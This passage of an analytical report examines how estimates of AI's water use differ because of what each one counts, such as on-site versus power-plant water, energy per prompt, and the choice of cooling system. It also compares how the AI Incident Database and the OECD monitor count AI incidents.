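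This argument is consequential, meaning that it concerns what would change if the data centre closed, and it is strong for a dam that already exists. Li and colleagues were answering an attributional question, which is how much of the water consumed in generating electricity should be assigned to the data centre. That share can include a dam's evaporation even if closing the data centre would save none of it. The two sides therefore disagree about a second boundary, within the power plant's figure, and most readers who see only the total will not know it exists.

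### Does operational control justify leaving out power plants?

The Gemini paper's stated principle is to count material energy sources under Google's "operational control", which the paper defines as the ability to implement changes to behaviour.

Excluding what Google doesn't control works for energy, but it cannot explain why the paper treats carbon and water differently. The carbon figure includes emissions from grid power plants, which Google doesn't run, and from hardware manufacturing, much of which happens in other companies' factories. The water figure leaves out the water used by both. If Google's lack of control were a reason to exclude a gas plant's cooling water, it would also be a reason to exclude the plant's carbon dioxide.

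One possible defence is that control determines only which electricity to count, and that each conversion then follows the usual rules for its own metric. The GHG Protocol created Scope 2 so that companies would count emissions from plants they don't own, while the standard measure of a data centre's water efficiency, which Google used, covers only water at the site. These rules explain how the mismatch came about, but they don't show that it is a good idea. Google argues in the same paper that earlier, narrower conventions for energy produce figures that are too low. In an accompanying blog post, it calculates that those conventions would give 0.12 mL of water per prompt, which it says "substantially underestimates the real operational footprint of AI".

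Google's contracts for clean power affect water as well as carbon, since wind turbines and solar panels evaporate very little. Google could argue that these contracts give it a kind of control over the carbon, but the same argument would apply to the water. Its choice of cooling system also affects how much electricity it needs from power plants. Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash* (2026) quotes a Google vice president, Bikash Koley, as saying that air cooling takes on average 10% more energy than evaporative cooling, and about twice that on a hot day. About two-thirds of Google's data centres use evaporative cooling.

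Suppose that Google switched all its data centers to air cooling, and that this raised each facility's total electricity use by 10%. On-site water would fall from 0.26 mL per prompt to almost nothing. Electricity would rise from 0.24 to about 0.26 Wh, and power-plant water from 0.75 to 0.83 mL. Counting only on-site water would show a saving of nearly 100%, while including power-plant water would show 18%. Both counts show that the switch saves water, but Google's metric would leave out the extra power-plant water, even though Google's decision caused it. Elsworth and colleagues expect Google's on-site rate in water-stressed areas to approach zero as air-cooled sites replace older ones.

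The best argument for treating water and carbon differently is that using a litre of water mainly affects the river or aquifer it came from. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a power plant emits it, so it makes sense to add up emissions from different places. Water also varies in quality, and data centres mostly use treated drinking water, while power plants mostly don't.

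Han, Li and colleagues (2026), including Ren, use the narrower boundary in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, counting only the water that data centres withdraw directly. They exclude the water used to generate electricity because it is usually not drinkable and so has little direct bearing on public water supply, their subject. They add that this indirect water is typically the larger amount and that it matters for regional watersheds.

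An on-site figure is legitimate, and there is a good reason to publish it separately from the total. But the argument against adding together water from unrelated rivers fits a local figure better than the one Google published, which already combines such water by averaging over data centres on several continents. The argument also doesn't justify the comparison to 50 mL, or the claim in Google's blog post that its method gives "the most complete view of AI's overall footprint".

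In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, Masley argues that Google wasn't hiding its definition, since it clearly defined its water metric as water used in data centres. Masley agrees with Ren that the comparison with earlier estimates was misleading, but complains that The Verge reported the missing water without saying how much there was. Masley estimates a total of 1.62 mL per prompt, based on 0.3 Wh per prompt and 4.52 litres per kWh for the power plants that supply US data centres. Using the Google paper's figure of 0.24 Wh would give 1.34 mL. In both cases, counting the omitted water raises the total by a large proportion, though the total is still small.

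### The bottle of water per email

A much larger estimate had already shaped the public argument. In September 2024, Verma and Tan's *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, published in The Washington Post, reported how much water and electricity ChatGPT uses to write a 100-word email with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Ren had done the calculation for an average American data centre. According to illuminem's summary of the article, the results were 519 mL of water and 0.14 kWh of electricity. Other outlets, including Fortune, repeated the 519 mL figure.

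The 519 mL estimate for an email is about 2,000 times Google's 0.26 mL and 31 times the 16.9 mL that Ren's team had calculated for a GPT-3 request. The boundary can't explain the increase from 16.9 mL to 519 mL, because both figures include water used by data centres and power plants. The water per unit of energy is also similar, at 3.7 litres per kWh for the email and 4.2 for the GPT-3 request. The increase comes from the energy figure, which rose from 4 Wh to 140 Wh.

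Ren has not published a derivation of the 140 Wh. The Post referred readers to the paper by Li and colleagues for the method, but that paper's worked example is GPT-3 at 4 Wh. Masley tried to reconstruct the missing step from a podcast interview in which Ren said that writing two emails with GPT-4 takes enough energy to drive a Tesla Model 3 for a mile, or about 137 Wh per email. Ren also described extrapolating to GPT-4, which is rumoured to have 1.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), from smaller open models, including Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion. Masley estimated that Llama-3-70B would use about 5.1 Wh for an email of that length. GPT-4 would be about 26 times as large, which gives 133 Wh.

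If this reconstruction is right, one large mistake was to scale energy with the total number of parameters. According to a 2023 leak, GPT-4 was a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. In GPT-4's case that was about 280 billion, which is 4 times Llama's size instead of 26. Masley also identifies three other problems:

- The Llama figure assumed that energy rises in proportion to the length of the reply, which overstated it by about 1.5 times.
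- The measurements came from test conditions that used 4 to 20 times as much energy as a commercial service.
- The Post may have applied an estimate for about 150 words to an email of 100.

Multiplying all the corrections together reduces 140 Wh to between 0.5 and 2.6 Wh.

The range depends on guesses. OpenAI has never confirmed GPT-4's design, and Masley acknowledges that the errors are not fully independent, so multiplying them may overcorrect. Masley calculates that an email written with GPT-4 used about 0.3 mL of water in the data centre, "surprisingly close" to Google's figure. That result uses the bottom of the range, and the top would give about 1.4 mL.

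Even without the reconstruction, there are two reasons to doubt the 140 Wh figure. A server of the kind that ran GPT-4 draws about 10 kilowatts, so writing one email would have to occupy the whole machine for about 50 seconds to use 140 Wh, but such servers handle many requests at once. The figure is also nearly nine times the 16 Wh that Li and colleagues cite for a request to Falcon-180B, which uses the most energy of the models they mention.

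The boundary did affect how people understood the bottle. Masley grants that the Post made clear that much of the water was used off-site, but says that many people who saw only the graphic thought the data centre used all of it. If the split was the same as for GPT-3 in an average US data centre, only about 68 mL of the 519 mL evaporated on site. Correcting that misunderstanding would shrink the on-site figure by a factor of about 8, and correcting the energy estimate would shrink it by a further factor of 50 or more, if Masley is right.

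One error in this debate came from a mix-up over units rather than from boundaries or energy. It made a data centre near Santiago, Chile, appear to need about 1,000 times too much water relative to the local population. WIRED (2025) reported that the journalist Karen Hao thanked Masley for finding the mistake.

### Ren's revised estimate

At a briefing for science writers in November 2025, Ren was more conciliatory about the competing figures. The Council for the Advancement of Science Writing's *Uncovering the tangled story behind AI's water use* quotes Ren as saying that "all of the numbers can be correct within their own context" but that comparing them directly is "not really meaningful". When asked, Ren said that nobody knows the true footprint of a query.

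In May 2026 Masley published part of an email exchange in which Ren wrote that the 2024 bottle estimate was "time-specific, assumption-based" and should not be applied to today's systems. Ren's new figure for an average chatbot prompt was about 15 mL, of which roughly 5 mL evaporates in the data centre. Masley noted that Ren remains the more worried of the two about AI's total water use.

The revision cuts the 2024 figure by a factor of about 35 while counting the same kinds of water use. Ren now also gives the on-site part separately, which makes the remaining disagreement with Google easier to understand. Ren's figure is 5 mL for data centres alone, 19 times Google's 0.26 mL, and 15 mL with power plants included, about 15 times Google's converted 1.0 mL. The order of the comparison hardly matters this time, since adding power plants multiplies Ren's on-site figure by 3 and Google's by 3.9.

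Most of the disagreement therefore comes from factors other than the boundary. The published part of the exchange doesn't give the energy use behind the 15 mL, but it can be estimated from the power-plant water. At 3.14 to 4.35 litres per kWh, 10 mL implies about 2.3 to 3.2 Wh per prompt, or 10 to 13 times Google's 0.24 Wh. The 5 mL on site also implies more evaporation per kWh than Google reports for its own data centres. Some of the energy gap could arise from comparing an average chatbot prompt with Gemini's median one. Google could help test this by publishing its mean energy per prompt and the length of its prompts, and Ren could help by publishing the energy assumption.

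In August 2025, Ren and de Vries-Gao correctly pointed out that Google had compared estimates with different boundaries. Correcting for this changes the ratio between the estimates by a factor of about 4 to 8. But even if both sides counted the water used by power plants, their estimates would still differ 15-fold, mainly because they disagree about how much electricity a prompt uses.

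## Which water figure fits which decision

A county considering a data centre needs to know how much water the whole site will take from its supply. A national government needs totals for all sites and the power plants that supply them. Adding indirect water, such as the water power plants use, can raise these totals by a larger factor than it raises the figure for a prompt.

### How much water US data centres consume

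Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory wrote the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* at the request of Congress. They estimated that US data centres consumed 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023 (about 17 billion gallons), and that the power plants supplying their electricity consumed nearly 800 billion litres more (211 billion gallons).

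The on-site figure comes from simulations of cooling systems. For the indirect figure, the team assigned each county to a balancing authority, an organisation that matches electricity supply and demand on one part of the grid. The team then worked out which power plants supplied each authority, including imports from neighbouring ones, and how much water those plants consumed. Data centres used 176 billion kWh in 2023, and generating each kWh consumed an average of 4.52 litres of water, which gives an indirect figure of 796 billion litres.

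That rate includes evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (Talukder, Bin Rahim and colleagues, 2026) puts the US average without hydropower at up to 1.8 litres per kWh, which would reduce the indirect total to about 320 billion litres. Shehabi and colleagues also had no site-level data on clean-power contracts or on generators that data centres run themselves. The laboratory's update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), covers only electricity. It estimates 192 billion kWh for 2024 and projects 649 billion for 2030.

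Other estimates give a very different balance between direct and indirect water. Guidi and Dominici (2026), in *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, estimated that 472 large US data centres consume 74 billion litres a year on site and 226 billion through electricity, or 128 billion if reservoirs are left out. Morrison and Moore, in *Data Centers Consume 80-215% More Water When Power Generation Is Included*, paired the average Google data centre with a typical gas plant in the south-eastern United States. They were writing for the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group. Dividing each estimate by the electricity used makes them comparable:

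| Estimate | On site (L/kWh) | Power plant (L/kWh) | Indirect litres per direct litre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shehabi and colleagues, all US data centres | 0.38 | 4.52 | 12 |
| Guidi and Dominici, large data centres | 0.64 | 1.95 | 3.1 |
| Guidi and Dominici, without reservoirs | 0.64 | 1.10 | 1.7 |
| Morrison and Moore, Google site and gas plant | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

The ratio of indirect to on-site water use ranges from 0.8 to 12, so no standard multiplier can turn an on-site figure into a total. If a council multiplied its local data centre's on-site use by 12 to estimate indirect use, the result could be many times too high if a gas plant supplied the electricity.

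### Cooling water and electricity water as two problems

Guidi and Dominici of Harvard argue that a single total does not show who can act on it. They mapped on-site water use by river basin and electricity-related water use by balancing authority. Basins with both heavy cooling demand and high water stress are mainly in the west and south-central United States, while the grid regions with the heaviest electricity-related water use are often in the east. Three of the 24 balancing authorities account for 59% of the electricity-related water use, while it takes 16 of the 85 basins to reach 51% of the cooling water.

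The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026), Harvard's own summary, treats the water used for cooling and the water used to generate electricity as two separate problems. Local water managers can deal with cooling through permits, recycled water and drought plans. The water used to generate electricity is a matter for utilities, grid planners and large buyers of power, and decisions in three grid regions would affect most of it.

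Guidi and Dominici gave every site the same cooling efficiency, so the cooling map shows where companies have built capacity but not how individual sites perform. Their strictest category for water used to generate electricity also relies on water stress at the data centres, although the water evaporates at power plants that may be far away. In every scenario they tested, the burdens from cooling and electricity generation fell in different places, but the maps can't show which rivers the power plants are straining.

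### Withdrawal and consumption

Withdrawal is the water taken from a river, lake or aquifer, and consumption is the part that doesn't return. Masanet adds a third term, input, for the water that reaches a facility. Input can be smaller than withdrawal because utilities' pipes leak.

According to *There are many ways to minimise water use related to AI operations*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, US data centres withdrew about 35 billion gallons (132 billion litres) of water in 2023, twice what they consumed. US power plants withdraw 11.6 gallons per kWh and consume 1.2. Many older plants pump river water through once and return it warmer. At these rates, power plants withdrew about 7.7 trillion litres to supply data centres with electricity, nearly 60 times what the data centres withdrew themselves, and consumed 12 times what the data centres consumed.

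Consumption is the better figure for judging effects on people and ecosystems downstream, because they lose the water that evaporates. Withdrawal matters more to a utility, which has to treat and pump every litre regardless of how much comes back as wastewater.

Mixing withdrawal and consumption figures produces misleading comparisons. The average US home takes in 522 litres a day for indoor use, but most of that water goes back down the drain, as Masanet points out. Comparing the 66 billion litres that data centres consumed with this household intake gives about 350,000 homes. Comparing data centres' withdrawals with household intake gives about 700,000 homes, and comparing consumption with consumption would give far more than 350,000. Of the 18 studies in Masanet's review that made comparisons of this kind, only seven compared like with like and cited a source.

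### Why a litre matters more in some places

Talukder, Ren and colleagues multiply each litre by a scarcity factor for the county and month in which it evaporates. The factors come from a model called AWARE-US, which subtracts the demand for water from the amount available. Nearly three-quarters of the 4,147 US data centres they examined face at least one month of elevated water stress a year. They warn that moving computing work to save litres can increase the scarcity-adjusted total if the new site draws power from plants in drier places.

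A simpler measure is depletion, the share of a basin's renewable water that people consume. *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (Alston, Love and Haider, 2026) models three proposed data centres in Michigan with a combined maximum demand of 4,625 megawatts. With all three in the south-east of the state, as their developers propose, depletion rose by 6.7 percentage points in the worst-affected basin. Spreading the same data centres across the state reduced the largest rise to 2.8 points, although total water consumption barely changed.

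The model also showed increases of 0.8 to 1.5 points in four basins that would have no data centres, only power plants responding to the extra demand. One of these basins already had relatively high depletion and ended up with the second-highest level among the eight most affected basins.

Scarcity-adjusted litres depend on a model's estimates of how much water is available and who needs it. They are useful for comparing locations, but a utility can't size a pipe with them, so publishers should give the physical litres too.

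### Approving a site and planning supply

For a county or a water utility, the most useful figure is how much water the site will withdraw from the local system, compared with what that system can supply. State or national percentages can make a large local burden look negligible. The OECD article reports that data centres accounted for less than 0.5% of Virginia's water withdrawals in 2023, but up to 30% or more of the supply in at least a couple of small municipalities. Latitude Media reports that Google used about 550 million gallons in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2025, nearly 40% of the city's consumption.

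Annual totals also hide how much water use rises on the hottest days, when households and cooling systems both need more. In Arizona, a data centre's use in a summer month can be nearly twice its average. Some companies applying to build in Newton County, Georgia, asked for more water per day than the whole county uses during summer heatwaves.

Google objects to treating such requests as forecasts. Latitude Media reports that officials in Botetourt County, Virginia, agreed to supply a planned Google campus with up to 2 million gallons a day by 2028, possibly rising to 8 million. Ben Townsend, Google's head of infrastructure and sustainability, says multiplying such a maximum by 365 is a "peak capacity fallacy" because the maximum covers events such as fires and the hottest day of the year. He is right about annual use, but a utility has to size its pipes and treatment plants for the maximum.

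Han and colleagues use withdrawal as their main measure of the water supply and wastewater capacity that data centres need. Researchers have largely neglected peaks, and Masanet found that only one of 31 studies estimated them. A county should ask for both the annual total and the maximum daily figure. It should also ask where the water comes from, since recycled wastewater puts less pressure on drinking water.

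### Choosing a cooling system

A company choosing between evaporative and air cooling needs figures for both direct and indirect water. Air cooling lowers the total only if the water saved on site exceeds the water needed to generate the extra electricity it uses.

Estimates of the extra electricity vary. Google's figure is 10% on average. Han and colleagues cite company disclosures that water-cooled data centres can use 25 to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, so air-cooled ones can use 33 to 54% more. They also describe two Nevada sites run by the same company, where the one with mostly non-evaporative cooling had a PUE 6.4 to 10.2% higher than the other.

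The table below applies the 10% and 33% figures to a data centre with Google's average efficiency, which uses 1.15 litres on site per kWh of computing and has a PUE of 1.09. It assumes that air cooling uses no water on site.

| Electricity supply | Power plants (L/kWh) | Evaporative cooling, total (L) | Air cooling, 10% more electricity (L) | Air cooling, 33% more electricity (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
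| Solar | 0.1 | 1.26 | 0.12 (−90%) | 0.15 (−88%) |
| US average without reservoirs | 1.8 | 3.11 | 2.16 (−31%) | 2.62 (−16%) |
| US average with reservoirs | 4.35 | 5.89 | 5.22 (−11%) | 6.32 (+7%) |
| Washington State | 9.50 | 11.51 | 11.39 (−1%) | 13.81 (+20%) |

If air cooling needs 10% more electricity, it saves water overall unless power plants use more than about 10.6 litres per kWh. If it needs 33% more, the break-even point drops to 3.2 litres per kWh, which lies between the US averages with and without reservoirs. Whether reservoirs are counted can therefore reverse the advice on using air cooling to save water.

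In the table, air cooling saves the most water with solar power and the least with Washington's dams, though both supplies are renewable. But the choice of cooling system is a consequential question, so the argument for leaving out evaporation from existing reservoirs applies, and Alston and colleagues set hydropower's rate to zero. The row without reservoirs is therefore a better guide than the two below it. The solar row applies only if the company's extra demand leads someone to build more panels.

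Alston and colleagues simulated how Michigan's power plants would respond to a data centre with 200 megawatts of computing equipment:

| Cooling system | Electricity (billion kWh a year) | On-site water (billion L) | Power-plant water (billion L) | Total (billion L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative | 3.08 | 6.45 | 4.48 | 10.93 |
| Hybrid | 2.76 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 7.19 |
| Air | 4.06 | 0.21 | 5.91 | 6.12 |

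Air cooling used 32% more electricity than evaporative cooling but 44% less water in total. It used 6.24 billion litres less water on site and 0.98 billion kWh more electricity, so it would reduce total water use on any grid where generating the extra electricity took less than about 6.4 litres of water per kWh. In the model, generating it took about 1.5 litres per kWh.

These are pessimistic cases because the researchers used the least efficient values in the laboratory's range for medium-sized data centres with evaporative or air cooling. The hybrid system, which switches to outside air when the weather allows, looks better partly because they used the most efficient values for the time it runs on outside air.

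New equipment may weaken the trade-off. Masanet explains that servers able to run with coolant at 45°C can release their heat through dry coolers, without a chiller or evaporation, even when the outside air is 40°C. Many companies now advertise "closed-loop" systems, but the term often describes only the sealed pipes around the servers, and the building may still release its heat through an evaporative tower. Masanet estimates that filling the sealed chilled-water loops of a data centre with 100 megawatts of computing equipment takes only 0.5 to 1.5 million litres, about as much as three to eight US homes use indoors in a year.

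### When a rule counts only one kind of water

Under a rule that limited only on-site water, air cooling would count as an improvement of nearly 100% everywhere. Suppose air cooling needed 54% more electricity, the top of the range from company disclosures, and the extra came from coal plants using 2.6 litres of water per kWh. For the data centre with Google's average efficiency, total water use would then rise by about 9%, while the regulated figure would fall to zero.

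Scarcity can also make air cooling the worse choice even when it reduces total water use. In the Michigan simulation, air cooling saves 6.24 billion litres at the site and adds 1.43 billion at power plants. If water were more than 4.4 times as scarce at the power plants as at the data centre, air cooling would increase the scarcity-adjusted total.

A rule that counts only on-site water would also rank air cooling far ahead of the hybrid system, which uses 3 billion litres more at the site. When water used at power plants is included, the hybrid uses only about 1.1 billion litres more, and it saves 1.3 billion kWh of electricity a year. At the US average emission rate, that saving avoids roughly 450,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A wet region with a carbon-intensive grid might reasonably prefer the hybrid.

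A rule that counted only the total would also fail, because the total doesn't show where the water comes from. In the first cooling table, an evaporative data centre on solar power uses 1.26 litres per kWh of computing, and an air-cooled one on the average US grid uses 5.22. The first would pass a limit of 2 litres per kWh and the second would fail. Yet the first takes more than 90% of its water from the local supply, possibly in a desert, while the second takes none. Such a rule also couldn't distinguish the clustered sites from the dispersed ones in the Michigan example.

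Regulators would do better to limit local withdrawals based on what the basin can supply, and to deal with the water used to generate electricity through grid planning. A single limit covering both would let a saving in one river basin offset a shortage in another.

### What companies disclose

*Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a white paper that the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey presented on his website, covers the 20 largest data-centre operators. Seven publish no figure for on-site water per kWh. Among the rest, some report withdrawal, some report consumption and some don't specify which. Amazon Web Services, which funded the research, had the lowest figure, followed by Meta. The authors say they kept full control of the analysis. The paper excludes water used at power plants.

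Google has published water use by location since late 2022, after a legal dispute over records in The Dalles. Latitude Media reports that Meta, Amazon and Microsoft don't publish figures for each site. Meta reported that its data centres consumed 776 million gallons on site in 2023, 95% of the company's total. That total evidently excludes water used by power plants. Meta separately publishes an estimate of the water used to generate its electricity, which Li and colleagues used to calculate their rate of 3.7 litres per kWh.

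None of these figures isolates AI's water use. De Vries-Gao (2025), in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, notes that operators don't separate AI from other computing in their environmental reports, and that many don't disclose enough to calculate even a total for their data centres. His estimate of AI's water footprint in 2025 therefore ranges from 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres. He recommends that governments require companies to disclose more.

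In June 2026 Google published five commitments that it wants the industry to adopt. It promises to replenish more water than it consumes by 2030, help pay for local water infrastructure, use air cooling or recycled water where supplies are at high risk, report its water use every year and look for alternatives to fresh water. Axios noted that none of these was new on its own. In 2024 the company replenished about 64% of the fresh water it consumed.

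Google's replenishment target covers water consumed "at our sites". Morrison and Moore, drawing on Google's own reports, give 10.5 billion gallons (40 billion litres) of on-site consumption and 42.4 billion kWh of electricity. At Meta's rate of water use per kWh, generating that electricity would take about 157 billion litres, so Google could meet its target by replenishing about a fifth of the combined total. Google's wind and solar contracts might justify a lower estimate for electricity. A company-wide target also lets a surplus in one river basin offset a deficit in another.

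Google's page also states that US data centres use less than 1% of the water Americans put on their lawns. This is true only of on-site water. Latitude Media equates 1% of lawn watering with about 33 billion gallons, so adding the laboratory's estimate of indirect water use would raise the share to about 7%.

### What governments require

Masanet counts more than 120 local, state and federal policies on data-centre water that US lawmakers have introduced since January 2025, though many are only proposals. Illinois failed to pass a bill requiring "responsible" energy and water use at data centres, according to reporting cited in *Beyond PUE* (2026). By July the state was considering a requirement for water-efficient cooling systems, which could have the weakness of an on-site rule if it ignored electricity. *Water & Data Centers*, a Water Foundation paper for water advocates and their funders,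 found that legislators in at least 11 states had introduced bills for data-centre moratoriums by early 2026, and that dozens of cities and counties had passed moratoriums.

The Water Foundation wants companies to report projected and actual water use, consumption and peak demand. Those are the right figures for counties and utilities, if the law defines them. A law that required only "water usage effectiveness", the industry's standard measure, would leave it unclear which water to count. Masanet explains that the international standard has three versions: the first counts all the water entering the site, the second subtracts some of the water that leaves for reuse, and the third adds water used at power plants. None of the 31 studies in the review stated which version its figures followed.

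For indirect water, governments could require each site to report its electricity use, its power contracts and any generators of its own. Analysts could then calculate the water used at power plants, including or excluding reservoirs, based on either average or additional generation. If companies reported only a finished estimate of indirect water, each could choose the method that suited it.

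## How public databases count AI incidents

Counts of AI incidents depend on what each database includes. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* gives totals from two public databases. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), recorded 435 in January 2026. It averaged 326 a month over the previous six months, about eleven times the AI Incident Database's monthly rate for 2025.

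Both databases rely mainly on news reports, and both show a steep rise. They differ in what they accept as an incident, who or what decides, and when they combine several stories into one entry.

### What the AI Incident Database counts

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors check whether each submission describes a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the event, whether harm occurred or nearly occurred, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge the system's causal role, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Deliberate misuse counts, and the editors don't rule on whether an allegation is true.

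A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm, but if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, that usually isn't. The guide normally excludes forecasts, general criticism, ordinary outages, errors that occur only in testing, and demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited. Some of these go into a separate category called "issues".

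The guide also separates an incident from the reports about it. A second article, a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation is normally added to the existing entry. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used a copy of the database with 6,787 reports on 1,405 incidents, so a count of reports would have been nearly five times as high. Entries can still overlap, because the October 2026 version of the guide allows separate entries for a coordinated campaign and one notable part of it.

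Editors date an entry by when the harm happened, or by the date of a lawsuit or news report if they can't establish that. An incident reported late therefore adds to an earlier year's total, and Stanford HAI warns that past totals keep changing. The criteria for what counts as an incident also change. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* describes them as adaptive, with a growing set of rules, because people still disagree about what counts as AI.

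### What the OECD monitor counts

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The monitor records both and lets users filter for either. Stanford's chart shows only incidents, so the 435 excludes hazards.

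Software does most of the work:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same happening, and passes on the groups tagged with AI topics.
2. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models then label each article separately. If most of the articles in a group have a different label from the group, the group takes theirs.
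4. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar existing entries and decides whether to merge them.

The service adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Court cases and follow-up stories often come months later, so one death can produce several entries.

The OECD adopted this method in November 2024, replacing older machine-learning techniques, and has been relabelling earlier entries with it. A trend that spans that date may partly reflect the change of method.

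### How the rules change the total

Two September 2026 entries on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* show how its rules differ from those of the AI Incident Database. One incident, dated 14 September, concerns Iowa's plans for spending money from a settlement with Meta over harm to teenagers. The AI Incident Database's rules would normally treat the settlement as a response to an existing incident. Another incident involves researchers who showed that AI tools could match Georgia voters to their ballots. The AI Incident Database's guide would normally exclude this as a demonstration without an attack.

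The hazard category is even looser and includes a United Nations official's warning about AI risks and a study of overreliance on chatbots. Two entries dated 12 September both cover AI executives' public support for slowing development and appear to report the same news.

By mid-2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD's total was about 6 times as large without hazards and 10 times as large with them. By early December, the OECD page listed about 19,672 incidents and hazards, roughly 2,000 more than in mid-September, an increase of about 25 a day.

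The ratio also varies by subject, so a researcher can't multiply one database's count by a standard factor to predict the other's. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 47 from the AI Incident Database and 141 from a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository. On this subject, the monitor yielded 24 times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database.

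In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tried to apply one definition of an incident to all three collections. They checked whether each OECD record described actual harm to which AI had contributed, and merged records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and 6,129 only from the OECD. The OECD monitor listed about 17,600 entries around that time. Removing hazards, repeats and overlaps cut its contribution by roughly two-thirds, but it still supplied most of the incidents. Much of the gap between the databases comes from the monitor's wider coverage.

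### What reaches the news

To reach either database, a harm first needs someone to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell somebody who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps as a funnel. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States gets through easily, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may fail at every step, even if it harms far more people.

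The databases have different gaps. Stanford HAI considers the AI Incident Database's records higher in quality because people review them, but says its coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The database also depends on a small group of volunteers. By mid-2026, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, mostly articles they happened to read. The OECD's multilingual feed has broader coverage, and its September entries include political deepfakes in Bosnia and Mexico, but it too covers only what news outlets publish.

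Media-based counts can rarely be checked against official records, but they can for self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most 4 incidents in any month, while the state had as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

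The researchers also used each series to label every month with the stage the risk had reached, such as rare, expanding or under control. The two sets of labels agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Part of the mismatch arose because the database's set included supervised Tesla cars and some events outside California. Even so, the database's monthly count was a poor guide to how many collisions companies reported.

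Reporting delays also vary by subject. Reports of self-driving incidents arrived an average of 170 days after the event, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. Comparing the two over recent months would therefore make deepfakes look relatively more common than they were.

### One question put to both databases

Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know whether chatbots were becoming more dangerous for people at risk of self-harm. They began by fixing the question in four parts, a format that could also help publishers disclose a boundary:

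- **Subject:** conversations between US users and conversational AI systems.
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- **Risk event:** the system encourages the self-harm or fails to discourage it.
- **Timeframe:** each calendar year, comparing 2024 with 2025.

They then used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for entries that met the description. It found 2 for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three reported safety tests in which researchers drew out harmful replies. The other three covered whole groups: a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on the Character.AI platform, a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a review of chatbot personas designed to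 promote harm.

The team also estimated how many harms each entry represented. The 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, and the 2 entries for 2024 represented 2. The number of entries rose sixfold, while estimated harms rose between 5,000-fold and 55,000-fold. Nearly all of the 2025 harms came from the statistic in OpenAI's statement and the persona review, so the increase shows little about how chatbots' behaviour changed between the two years.

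The team filtered the OECD monitor for US incidents involving chatbots or generated content that had led to death, injury or psychological harm. This gave 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed stories about general patterns and merged duplicates, 1 individual case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025, with 4 harms among those 3 cases. Repeated coverage and general stories accounted for nearly all of the apparent increase of 69.

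| Count | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AI Incident Database, harms represented | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000–55,000 times |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
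| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Both databases show a threefold rise in individual cases, although their figures differ widely when entries are counted instead. This agreement is encouraging, but the numbers are too small to establish a trend, and both databases probably draw on many of the same news stories.

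### How the researchers estimated the rate

None of the database counts show whether an average conversation became safer. To find out, the researchers needed to divide the counts by exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm to occur. No company or agency publishes the number of relevant conversations, so the researchers estimated it from other figures.

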